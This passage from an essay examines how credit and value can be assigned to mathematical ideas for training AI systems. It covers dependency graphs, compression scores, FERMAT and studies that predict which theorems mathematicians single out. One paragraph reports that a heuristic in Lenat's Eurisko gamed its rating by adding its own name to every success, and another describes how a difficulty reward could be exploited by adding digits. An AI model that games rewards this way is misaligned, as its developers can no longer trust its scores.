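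If Merton is right, most discoverers earn little counterfactual credit. But he rejects the conclusion that all but one of the co-discoverers were superfluous. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. With fewer people trying, the discovery might not have come when it did.

An idea can also go unnoticed after publication, as Heegner's proof did. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of reaching someone who will build on it. With two independent papers, the chance that at least one does is 51% (1 − 0.7²), so the second adds 21 percentage points. On these assumptions, Ann and Ben would each earn some counterfactual credit after all. The same probably holds for Bolyai and Lobachevsky, since most mathematicians overlooked both for decades.

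Merton's account also allows for genius. He thinks other people would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. A great scientist can therefore save a lot of time in total, even if none of the discoveries depended on that scientist alone.

### What graphs of theorems can measure

Nobody can observe how mathematics would have developed without Lobachevsky, so large-scale studies have mostly relied on logical dependence and citation. In a dependency graph, each statement is a node with links to the statements its proof uses.

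The largest such graph, *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary mathematical papers as well as Lean. It includes 11.7 million theorem-like statements extracted from preprints and 18.3 million candidate dependencies between them. The team used three methods to find these links and had a separate language model check the results within 500 papers. The model confirmed 98.8% of the links based on explicit references, 76.6% of those based on nearby wording, and 42.7% of those based on shared notation. It also found 6,372 links that all three methods had missed, compared with 9,855 correct links they had found. In the missed links, the author had typically used an earlier result without saying so.

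Only about a fifth of the candidate links connect different papers, and those links matter most for dividing credit over decades. The graph might also help find multiple discoveries, because Kurgan and colleagues can match statements by meaning, but they have not yet looked for the same result in different papers. They cite a study of withdrawn preprints in which authors said their work was not new in 357 of 14,839 withdrawals (2.4%).

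Lean records every dependency, but many of the links have little to do with mathematical importance. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 308,129 items in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and 8.4 million links between them. Lean inserted 74.2% of the links automatically. The second most used item, with 69,580 uses, is the rule that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a staple of number theory, is not in the top 100. Li and colleagues conclude that a central position in the network reflects technical utility rather than mathematical depth.

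The counts still reflect importance to some extent. The definitions of a category, the real numbers and a topological space, which mathematicians would agree are important, are also among the most heavily used items. Removing the links that exist only for technical reasons in Lean would probably give more sensible rankings. Even then, a high count would partly reflect how contributors chose to organise the library.

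In *Connected Theorems*, Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a version of PageRank to calculate influence scores for 1.88 million theorems. A theorem scores highly if influential theorems cite it, and each theorem divides its influence among those its proof cites. A citation has weight 1 if the two papers have no author in common, 0.1 if they share an author, and 0.05 if both theorems are in the same paper. A theorem that makes one citation of each kind would pass on about 87%, 9% and 4% of its influence. This rule for structural credit assignment discourages self-citation, but the exact weights are arbitrary. Bérczi and colleagues have not yet tested how much their rankings of fields depend on such choices.

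Their scores also include prestige. Papers score higher for appearing in a top-20 journal, authors score higher for having spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and some of this passes to their theorems. Two equally useful theorems can therefore score differently because one has a more famous author. The data include only published papers that also exist as preprints, which leaves out nearly everything from before 1991. The scores may be useful for comparing recent work, but they cannot settle how much Riemann or Eilenberg contributed.

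Any rule that treats all citations alike ignores the different ways papers use earlier work. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) distinguish these uses by what else a paper cites. They count a cited work as a foundation if the paper cites it mainly alongside later papers that build on it, and as an extension if the paper cites it mainly alongside the work's own sources. A paper that cites neither those later papers nor those sources is usually using the work as a self-contained tool. Across science as a whole, papers mention tools 1.31 times on average, foundations 1.59 times and extensions 1.82 times.

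A more basic problem is that a dependency graph normally holds only one proof of each theorem. Removing any premise breaks that proof, so every premise looks indispensable. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, stresses that a link means only that this proof uses a result, not that every proof must. Park proposes recording which premises a proof needs jointly and which proofs are alternatives. One could then work out which sets of results are enough to prove a theorem, which is the information the Shapley value requires. The graph would still omit any proof that nobody looked for because the theorem already had one.

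### Inspiration, analogy and failed attempts

Much of what leads mathematicians to a result never appears in its proof. Li and colleagues note that proof assistants have no way to record what they call "soft" links, such as motivating insights, instructive counterexamples and analogies between fields. The matching calculations that brought Eilenberg and Mac Lane together led to category theory, but no theorem about categories uses the match as a premise.

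Failed attempts are missing from a graph of correct theorems for a similar reason. Hyperbolic geometry grew out of failed attempts to prove the parallel postulate, but a failed proof cannot be a premise of anything. The graph also has no node for Euler's false but useful equation for 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯.

Logical dependence can even run opposite to influence. Artin's law grew out of quadratic reciprocity, but it can be proved without the older theorem, which then follows as a special case. In a graph built from these proofs, quadratic reciprocity would depend on Artin's law and get no credit for inspiring it. A value model trained on labels from such a graph would learn to undervalue questions, analogies and instructive failures, and to overvalue handy lemmas.

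Some of the missing links could be recorded as the work happens. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) describes agents that start from one paper, follow its references and the papers that cite it, and build a graph of which theorems extend or refine earlier ones. When an agent proposes a conjecture, it links the conjecture to the theorems and relationships that motivated it. Human mathematicians rarely keep such records, but an AI system could do so routinely. A developer would still have to check that the theorems and relationships an agent reports actually led to the conjecture, especially if the records determined how much credit each earlier result received.

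## Scores computed from the mathematics itself

Rules for dividing credit apply only after a success, but a training run needs a score on the day a system proposes an idea. A program can calculate one from the idea, its proof and the existing library, without asking a mathematician or waiting for follow-up work. Most of these scores take seconds or hours to compute, so they satisfy premise 2, that training must use early signals, but they may have little to do with fruitfulness.

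### AM, Eurisko, Graffiti and HR

Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician), a program from the 1970s, explored elementary set theory and number theory using hand-written heuristics. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 of them. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) explains that some heuristics rated a concept by how many examples it had, or by its links to concepts already rated highly. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next, and rediscovered the primes this way.

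AM did not get much further. Its heuristics were fixed, and they gave less guidance as its concepts grew more remote from the sets it started with. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown added another explanation. AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a short Lisp program often happens to give another meaningful concept of elementary mathematics. AM's apparent skill at finding meaningful concepts therefore came partly from the notation, and this advantage faded as the concepts grew more complicated.

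Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could rate, modify and invent them. One new heuristic soon earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced something valuable. Eurisko rewarded every heuristic on that list, whether or not it had contributed, which is a failure of structural credit assignment.

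Siemion Fajtlowicz's computer program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the number of points in the largest set in which no two are joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Graffiti tested each inequality on a collection of graphs and kept it only if earlier conjectures did not already imply it. Its conjectures led to many published papers. However, Barkeshli and colleagues note that the user chose which properties it could use. It could relate existing concepts but not introduce new ones.

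HR, a program that Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, introduced new concepts by applying a small set of rules to old ones. It rated them with several simple measures, which Tsoukalas and colleagues later wrote as formulas. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build the concept. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of it. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, being prime has an applicability of 0.25, being even has 0.5, and being equal to itself has 1. Productivity is the share of the program's other concepts that use this one. The first two measures give high scores to simple and broad concepts, so they do little to steer a program toward deeper ones. Productivity comes closer to measuring fruitfulness, but a new concept always starts at zero because no other concept uses it yet.

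### Compression

Definitions save mathematicians from repeating themselves, and the savings multiply because definitions build on other definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 had about 600 lines. It would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as long if written out in Lean's most basic terms. This suggests scoring a new idea by how much it shortens the library.

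They quote a formula for this from research on libraries of computer programs. An abstraction A is a definition, function or lemma that replaces a longer construction with a single name. If P is the existing library, the utility of A is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A)

where cost is some measure of length. The abstraction scores well if the library becomes shorter by more than the abstraction itself takes to write down.

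Suppose a library of 1,000 words never uses the word "prime", but contains the phrase "whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself" 20 times. The phrase has 12 words, so replacing it with "prime" saves 11 words each time and brings the library down to 780. The definition, "A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself", costs 16 words. The utility is 1,000 − 16 − 780 = 204. It depends heavily on how often the phrase already occurs:

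| Times the phrase occurs | Length of rewritten library | Utility of "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −16 |
| 1 | 989 | −5 |
| 2 | 978 | 6 |
| 20 | 780 | 204 |

A compression score penalizes the many trivial truths that could be added to a library. If the library already contains A and B, adding "A and B" shortens almost nothing, so the addition has negative utility. The score would also have given the Legendre symbol some credit early on, because the symbol shortened the law of quadratic reciprocity and helped to shorten a proof of it.

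However, the formula measures only the effort of writing mathematics, not of finding it. Every new abstraction gives a prover one more thing to try at each step. Asvin G.'s 20-step proof with 100 options per step had 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. If new abstractions cut the proof to 10 steps but raise the options per step to 10,000, there are still 10⁴⁰ sequences. A developer could add a penalty for the extra options, but would have to decide how large to make it.

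Compression can also assign a higher utility to a rule that shortens thousands of proofs by one line each than to a deep theorem that few proofs use. Counting uses has the same problem, since the rule that everything equals itself is one of the most used items in Mathlib.

### Ideas whose uses lie ahead

The more serious weakness is that compression measures savings only on mathematics that somebody has already written. If all of an idea's uses are in the future, the rewritten library is as long as before, and the utility is minus the length of the idea's definition. The row of the example where the phrase never occurs shows this case.

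Lobachevsky's geometry would have scored poorly in 1830 because it did not shorten any existing proof. Category theory would have scored a little better in 1945, since topologists could use it at once to state what their methods of computing homology had in common. But that saving was small compared with the length of the 64-page paper that introduced the theory, and it did not reflect the later work on adjoint functors or programming languages. A low score would have been consistent with Eilenberg and Mac Lane's own view that one could do without the category concept.

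Compression also gives little reason to prefer one of the two definitions of a prime over the other. In a library about ordinary whole numbers, both definitions describe exactly the same numbers, so naming either property would shorten the library by about the same amount. The reason to prefer the definition about products comes from larger number systems, which such a library doesn't contain.

People can sometimes see a method's promise from a single use. *Peano* (2022) describes a system that learns proof tactics, and notes as a limitation that the system counts a tactic as useful only if it would have helped with many past problems. It contrasts this with a proof by Paul Erdős about what mathematicians now call Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number for groups of ten is the smallest number of people a party needs to guarantee that it contains ten who all know each other or ten who are all strangers.

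Erdős's method shows that a party of 100 people is not enough to guarantee a uniform group of ten, meaning one in which everyone knows each other or no one does. The party contains about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, and each group contains 45 pairs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair knows each other. The chance that all 45 tosses in a group agree is 2/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion, so the average number of uniform groups is about 0.98. Since the average is below 1, at least one arrangement of acquaintances must have no uniform group, though the proof doesn't find one.

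This one example was usually enough for mathematicians to recognise a new technique, now called the probabilistic method and widely used in combinatorics. A compression score would have counted only one use, set against the length added by stating the technique, as in the second row of the table. The mathematicians were presumably reacting to something else, perhaps that coin tosses had solved a problem that didn't involve chance, and that nothing in the argument was specific to parties. *Peano* suggests that future research work out what makes such a solution surprising.

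A developer could instead measure compression on a forecast of the future library. That would be much closer to measuring expected fruitfulness, but making the forecast is the original problem.

### Long proofs of short statements

Another score divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. The idea is that a short statement with a long proof is worth remembering, because quoting it saves a lot of work. Gangloff reports that Patel and co-authors used this ratio in 2026 and checked it against how much a theorem helps to compress the library. Barkeshli and colleagues define a similar quantity, which they call efficiency:

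E = m / l

Here l is the length of the statement and m is the total length of all the statements in its shortest proof. Fermat's Last Theorem scores very high because it takes one line to state and its proof is enormous.

The ratio of proof length to statement length is also high for many facts that nobody needs, because it measures how laborious a result is to prove, whether or not anything follows from it. Hardy's example of a theorem without seriousness, that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers of their kind, takes a line to state, but the most obvious proof checks all 9,000 four-digit numbers. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes gets a low score because its proof is only a few lines long.

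The ratio also penalises theorems whose proofs are short because their definitions are well chosen. Stokes' theorem is trivial to prove once its terms have the right definitions, and the main theorem in Bessis's unsubmitted preprint took only a few pages to prove. Both would score higher with worse definitions and longer proofs. A definition on its own has no proof, so the ratio cannot score it. Gangloff adds that the ratio misses the value of connecting distant fields, a limitation that Patel and co-authors themselves point out.

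In practice the ratio also depends on who wrote the proof. Gu et al. (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten proofs written by AI provers. The model cut their length by 87% on one standard set of test problems and by 57% on another. If a 20-word statement has a 1,000-word proof, the ratio is 50, but an 87% cut reduces it to 6.5 without changing the theorem or its consequences. Using the shortest possible proof, as Barkeshli and colleagues do, solves this in theory, but no program can find the shortest proof in general. A developer has to use the shortest proof found so far, and its length depends partly on how much effort went into shortening it.

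### Conjectures at the edge of a prover's ability

Some systems look for conjectures that their own prover can only just prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, an agent that starts from a set of axioms and learns to pose and solve its own problems. Its language model learns only from the mathematics the agent produces. The prover samples many possible lines of proof for each conjecture, and the probability of a successful one measures the conjecture's difficulty. Minimo is then trained to pose problems near the limit of what its prover can solve. STP, a 2025 system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, also has a conjecturer and a prover that train each other, and favours barely provable conjectures.

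This makes sense as a way to train a prover. A prover has little left to learn from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves gives it no successful proof to learn from. Minimo also learns from failed attempts, by treating each one as a successful proof of whatever intermediate results it reached. The difficulty signal is also immediate and needs no human judgement.

Difficulty is much less convincing as a measure of mathematical value. Gangloff points out that it depends on the prover as well as on the theorem. Suppose a prover can reliably multiply seven-digit numbers but usually fails with eight digits. Statements about the products of eight-digit numbers are then barely provable, and once the prover has been trained to handle those, statements about nine-digit numbers become the barely provable ones. The conjecturer can keep adding digits indefinitely without proposing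 anything a mathematician would want.

Important theorems can lose their score for the same reason. The infinitude of the primes might be barely provable for a prover early in training, but it scores nothing once every attempt succeeds, even though its consequences haven't changed. Tsoukalas and colleagues also note that Minimo works only with the definitions it starts from, so it could not have introduced the concept of a prime on its own.

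Rewarding simple novelty has a similar problem. An agent in a maze can learn well from a reward for every new place it visits, but most of what is new in mathematics is dull. Gangloff notes that a routine generalisation of a theorem is new but adds little, while a reformulation may add no new facts and yet shorten many proofs.

### FERMAT

Any score used alone has obvious counterexamples, so one option is to combine several. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a poor choice can do worse than one good measure. FERMAT, a system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues, uses a program to search for the combination and judges each candidate by what it leads to over a longer run.

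FERMAT treats the growth of a theory as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with links showing which were used to make others. An action applies one of nine rules for making definitions or one of four for making conjectures, or tries to prove or disprove a conjecture. For number theory, the existing automated prover Z3 attempts the proofs.

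The rules are simple but can be chained. Repeating "add 1" gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. One rule inserts "there is a z such that" before the relation "y equals x times z", which produces "x divides y". Another rule counts the numbers x that satisfy this, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that count to be 2 picks out the primes. At each step an agent has many other options, nearly all of them useless, so it needs some way to choose.

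FERMAT uses two kinds of reward. The long-term reward is 1 whenever the agent produces something on a fixed list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise. Tsoukalas and colleagues took 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems for number theory from an introductory book for training Olympiad contestants. They compiled another 67 for a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements. The short-term reward is an interestingness score that a small Python program gives each new item as soon as it appears. The agent uses these scores to decide what to do next.

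The aim is to find the scoring program whose choices lead to the largest expected return, counting only long-term rewards. A concept that is not on the list can therefore deserve a high score if it tends to lead to concepts that are. The scoring program works roughly like a value function, with the advantage that people can read it.

A method called EvoAbstract searches for good scoring programs. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes variations on the programs that have worked best so far, and trial runs in FERMAT decide which variations survive. Every eight rounds, the model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and saves them for reuse. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared this with FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary method that does not save such pieces, and with several of HR's measures. These are the average numbers of listed items that an agent found in a run of 60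 seconds:

| How the agent scored concepts | From zero and "add 1" | From basic arithmetic | In the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Programs by GPT-4o, average | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Programs by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
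| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved programs clearly beat the hand-made ones, especially when starting from basic arithmetic, where they found more than two and a half times as many items as comprehensibility did. The equal mixture of HR's measures did worse than comprehensibility alone. There is no good evidence that saving pieces of code helped, because EvoAbstract beat FunSearch in only one of the three settings, by 1.6 items, and its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

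Starting from zero and "add 1", the agent reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors, and starting from arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. In the finite field, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero. In general, it found few of the listed conjectures. The best programs also rated equality too highly, which is useful at the beginning but later filled the theory with redundant statements. By the time the agent discovered primes, the graph was so large that the agent could hardly do anything with them.

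The best result, 24 items, is only about 13% of the number theory list. But the runs lasted a minute and the evolution used a small model that is now old, so a developer with a current model and a larger budget would probably do much better.

### Rewarding rediscovery

Even with more computing, the long-term reward would still rely on hindsight. A textbook author, writing long after most of the 180 items on the list appeared, chose them as worth teaching. FERMAT doesn't have to wait for a concept's value to show because it uses these later judgments as labels.

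The agent can therefore earn the reward only by rediscovering a listed concept. If it invented a concept as fruitful as primality that no textbook contained, it would get 0, the same as for a useless definition. Evolution would favour a scoring program that led to the new concept only if the program also led to listed ones. The reward also depends on the date of the list. The same definition of a category would have earned 0 with a list of important definitions from 1940 and 1 with a list from 1970.

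The labels are also crude, because every item on the list is worth 1, from the fact that every number divides itself to the Goldbach conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward therefore counts the recognised items an agent reaches, not how much further mathematics each one made possible. Weighting the items by how much mathematics they led to would be closer to the goal, but someone would have to settle the questions of credit that such weights raise.

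Still, training on known successes is a reasonable way to learn a score for unknown ones, provided the score also works on new concepts. An evolved program scores a concept by general features, such as the balance between its examples and non-examples, which it can calculate for new concepts too. The figures in the table come from the same starting theories in which the programs evolved, so they do not show how well the programs would work from other starting theories. Testing whether computed scores match mathematicians' choices, including later ones, requires different data.

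Barkeshli and colleagues consider how to reward an agent for new abstractions an open problem, and researchers often avoid it by using a known target. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes conjectures from data, tries to prove them and adjusts to the results. They tested whether it could recover homology, starting from Euler's conjecture that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for every polyhedron. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and explaining such exceptions eventually led mathematicians to homology.

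The system completed the task. Aggarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They argue that the right combination of conjecturing, proving and looking for counterexamples can lead to concepts that people find interesting, even though nobody has defined "interesting". This is more encouraging than a high score on a fixed formula. But they chose a historical target because it is so hard to recognise whether a new idea is interesting. They also supplied the shapes as matrices recording which corners, edges and faces meet. A modern textbook would use this form to compute homology, but Euler did not have it.

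## Can later value be predicted? The tests so far

Each computed score has obvious failures, but several weak scores together can still predict well. Premise 3 is that no early signal predicts later value well enough to train on. Testing this requires a record of what mathematicians came to value, and predictions based only on what people could have known earlier. Two studies from 2026 come closest, one of individual theorems and definitions and the other of whole papers.

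### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff studied 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib and recorded three ways mathematicians single one out. The people who write a file may list the theorem among the file's main results (3,205 theorems). Curators may link to it from one of four lists, which include a well-known list of 100 theorems and a standard undergraduate syllabus. A comment in the library may also refer to it by name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems). Few theorems are singled out in more than one of these ways.

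The predictors are ex-ante features, properties a program can compute as soon as a result is proved. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the proof, and how evenly the proof draws on different subfields. Gangloff fitted a weight to each feature and tested the weights on files left out of the fitting. For comparison, a 2024 language model rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, without being given its name.

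Gangloff measures success by the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 2. The singled-out theorem wins five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The results for Mathlib were:

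| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Later usage | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Language-model judge | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

For theorems, the combined features clearly beat the best single feature, which reached an AUROC of about 0.72. Adding the judge's rating raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. These scores are good, but main results are rare. In a subfield with 1,000 theorems, 14 of them main results, the average main result would still rank below about 217 of the other 986 at an AUROC of 0.78.

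Adding later usage to the ex-ante features made almost no difference, changing the AUROC by at most 0.003. Gangloff finds this encouraging because an exploring agent could judge a theorem without waiting for anyone to use it. But the result may also mean that the labels record depth or fame rather than fruitfulness. If mathematicians had singled out theorems for their fruitfulness, one would expect later usage to help predict which ones they chose. Usage in Mathlib also reflects technical convenience, however, so this result doesn't settle what the labels measure.

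The three groups of mathematicians seem to have similar tastes. One shared set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each group. It gave higher scores to long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results and proofs that draw on several subfields. On a list of 100 theorems in Metamath, a separate library with a different logic, the same weights did almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (0.77 against 0.78). This is weaker evidence of a universal taste than a different list would give, because Mathlib's curators use the same 100 theorems.

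### Definitions

The predictors rank differently for definitions than for theorems. Later usage does best, the ex-ante features do much worse than they do for theorems, and the language-model judge is barely better than guessing. Weights fitted on theorems are almost useless for definitions, with an AUROC of 0.52. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for the work they make possible.

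Usage may succeed partly because of how people organise Mathlib. They often introduce a definition and then prove theorems about it in the same file, so a main definition tends to collect uses there.

In another test, Gangloff took the 7,577 definitions that existed on July 1, 2024, and tried to predict which would be in the most-used tenth about two years later. The ex-ante features added nothing (−0.002) to a prediction that already accounted for each definition's use in 2024. They added at most 0.013 to predictions of which definitions' use would grow most, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

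This is the best evidence for premise 3, and it concerns the kind of idea whose value can take longest to show. It also fits the case of Bessis's unsubmitted preprint, in which a reader would have seen only a modest change to known axioms. But Gangloff designed the features for theorems, then adapted them to definitions by treating the type of object defined as the statement and the defining expression as the proof. Gangloff suggests that a more systematic search for features might do better. The judge was also far weaker than the models of late 2026. Many of the definitions were already in use by July 2024, so their usage may already have reflected whatever their form could reveal. The test doesn't show how well one could predict the future of a definition nobody has used yet.

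### Choices that came later

Most of the theorem labels had existed for years when Gangloff collected them, so a predictor might have detected only fame. Gangloff therefore took the curated lists as they stood at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and predicted which theorems curators would add later. The features reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge reached 0.85 to 0.89. The features did at least as well on theorems whose text had not changed since the earlier date, so later editing does not explain their success.

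But the added theorems were mostly old. The judge's top-ranked theorems include the Cauchy–Davenport theorem, which Cauchy first proved in 1813, and Roth's theorem, from the 1950s. The curators were adding classical results to a young library, and the judge's training data already covered them. Gangloff accepts that in this test the judge predicts what curators will add more than how research will develop.

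Gangloff ran a harder test using citations, searching later papers for references to specific numbered results, such as Theorem 3.2, in papers from 2010 to 2018. In 4,244 papers, some results had been cited this way and others had not. In separating the two groups within each paper, the features alone reached an AUROC of 0.57, the judge 0.59, and the two together 0.60. A much simpler predictor did slightly better, at 0.625, using only whether the result was stated in the paper's introduction and whether it was labeled a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma. Adding the features and the judge to this predictor raised its AUROC by 0.025.

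This test is more relevant to premise 3 than the curated lists are, because other researchers made the choices, in some cases more than a decade after the original paper. The comparison is also hard, since results in the same paper share their authors, date and usually topic. Gangloff had to infer how each paper numbered its results, which probably introduced errors that lowered the scores. Even so, a single early signal that does little better than the authors' own choice of emphasis is a weak basis for a reward.

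To check whether the models were relying on memory, Gangloff tested them on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release. The task was to pick out the results that authors had stated in their introductions. The judge did slightly better on the new papers than on the old ones (0.70 against 0.67), so memory cannot be the main explanation. Weights fitted on the 2010–2018 papers worked as well on the new papers as weights fitted on the new papers themselves, so authors' habits of emphasis seem to have been fairly stable for about a decade. But authors choose what to emphasise when they write a paper, so this test provides no evidence about the paper's later value.

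### Choosing between close variants

An agent must also decide whether to generalize a theorem, weaken it or restrict it to a special case, and the choice may affect what others can do with the result. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, had a language model write variants of each, and kept the variants that a prover could prove. The task was to pick the original theorem out of a group, typically of six.

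The features ranked the real theorem first in 55% of groups, against 21% for a random choice. Nearly all of this success came from one kind of feature, which measured how predictable the statement was from the text before it in its file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem, so it reveals which statement is the real one. Without that kind of feature, the figure fell to 33%, about the same as the judge's 34%.

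Even the remaining advantage probably came from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff left one type of variant at a time out of the fitting, removed the features that most directly revealed how a variant was made, and tested the weights on the missing type. They picked out the real theorem little better than chance against weaker versions and more general ones, and scored special cases above it 84% of the time. A score that can separate an important theorem from a routine lemma may therefore not help find the theorem's best form.

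### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models as judges to predict which of two papers would have more citations. They later used one of these judges to train an idea generator, but only their tests on existing papers bear on premise 3. They made 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and date, from 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. Only 32,182 of the pairs are in mathematics, while 83% are in physics. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper when the pair is shown in each order.

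The version with the best overall accuracy chose correctly in 89.7% of mathematics pairs, up from 79.9% before this training. On mathematics papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, it scored 86.5%, up from 77.9%. That test had only 104 pairs, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Results on those pairs depended heavily on the underlying model. A much smaller version scored 89.4%, while a slightly larger version built on an older model scored 73.1%.

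These accuracies are high, but they do not measure quite what Tong and colleagues set out to predict. They define the impact of a paper p as the citations it can expect over an unlimited future:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + ⋯

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E is the expected value. This sum can be infinite, so Tong and colleagues compare two papers by tracking the difference between their running totals. The paper that ends up ahead as the number of years grows without limit has the higher impact.

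In practice, the label records which paper had more citations when they were counted. Citations to the 2025 papers were counted on July 22, 2026, when the oldest paper had been out for less than 19 months. The early count is a surrogate, a quantity measured early and used in place of an outcome that arrives late. Suppose paper A gets 10 citations a year for five years and then none, while paper B gets one a year forever. After five years A leads by 50 to 5, but B overtakes it in year 51. A label based on the five-year count would favor A, even though B has the higher impact under the definition.

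In their main test, Tong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the leading paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. This makes the labels less sensitive to chance, but it also makes the task easier. The filter would not remove the pair in the example, where A's early lead is very clear. For the 2025 mathematics papers, Tong and colleagues lowered the required lead to 12 citations and still found only 104 suitable pairs in a year of preprints. Adler and colleagues' figures suggest that most mathematics papers attract far too few early citations to qualify.

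These results differ greatly from those of Gangloff's citation test. A judge can often tell which of two papers will become much more popular, but has far more trouble telling which result within a paper other people will cite. Differences in the data and the choice of pairs each explain part of the gap.

A version of the judge trained only on computer science papers still improved on mathematics, from 79.9% to 83.3%. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that fields share scientific values. It could equally mean that the judge learned general signs of popularity, such as a broad topic in an active area. The full judge also predicted which papers would get more online attention, in news and social media for example, with 86.3% accuracy across all fields. That is close to its accuracy on citations, and few mathematicians would treat online attention as a sign that an idea will be useful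 in fifty years.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with high potential receive few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. To check whether the judge was relying on memory of the papers, they also tested it on 194 pairs from September to December 2025, posted after the release of the underlying model. It scored 81.4% across all fields, which is good evidence that it was not, but those papers were only seven to eleven months old when Tong and colleagues counted their citations.

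### Hilbert's forecast

Mathematicians have tried to predict the future of their subject over much longer periods. In Paris in August 1900, David Hilbert presented ten problems for the coming century, and he published a list of 23 soon afterwards. According to the historian Jeremy Gray, Hermann Minkowski advised Hilbert to try to look into the future, because people might then still be talking about the speech decades later.

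Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, thought it difficult and often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what science gains from it. He gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he called "very special and apparently unimportant". Attempts to prove it had led Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, which became central to number theory. Hilbert still offered criteria for choosing problems. A good problem should be clear and easy to understand, and hard enough to be attractive but not so hard that every effort fails.

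Many of the questions Hilbert chose turned out to matter. His first problem, about the sizes of infinite sets, led to work for which Paul Cohen won a Fields Medal in 1966. His eighth included the Riemann hypothesis. His ninth asked for the most general law of reciprocity, and the main partial answer is Artin's law, which later helped to show the value of the Legendre symbol. Even some of the vague problems were productive. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* argues that their vagueness encouraged mathematicians to work out the right questions.

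The omissions from Hilbert's list are more revealing. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, notes that Hilbert set no problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic as a subject, and gave little space to applied mathematics. Grattan-Guinness defends some of these gaps because the subjects were not yet part of the normal curriculum or research scene. He is more surprised by the absence of functional analysis, which studies collections of functions much as geometry studies collections of points. Its ideas were already circulating in the 1890s, Hilbert began intensive work on closely related questions in 1903, and one of its basic objects is now called a Hilbert space. Like Mac Lane with computer science, Hilbert did not foresee the importance of a subject he was unusually well placed to understand.

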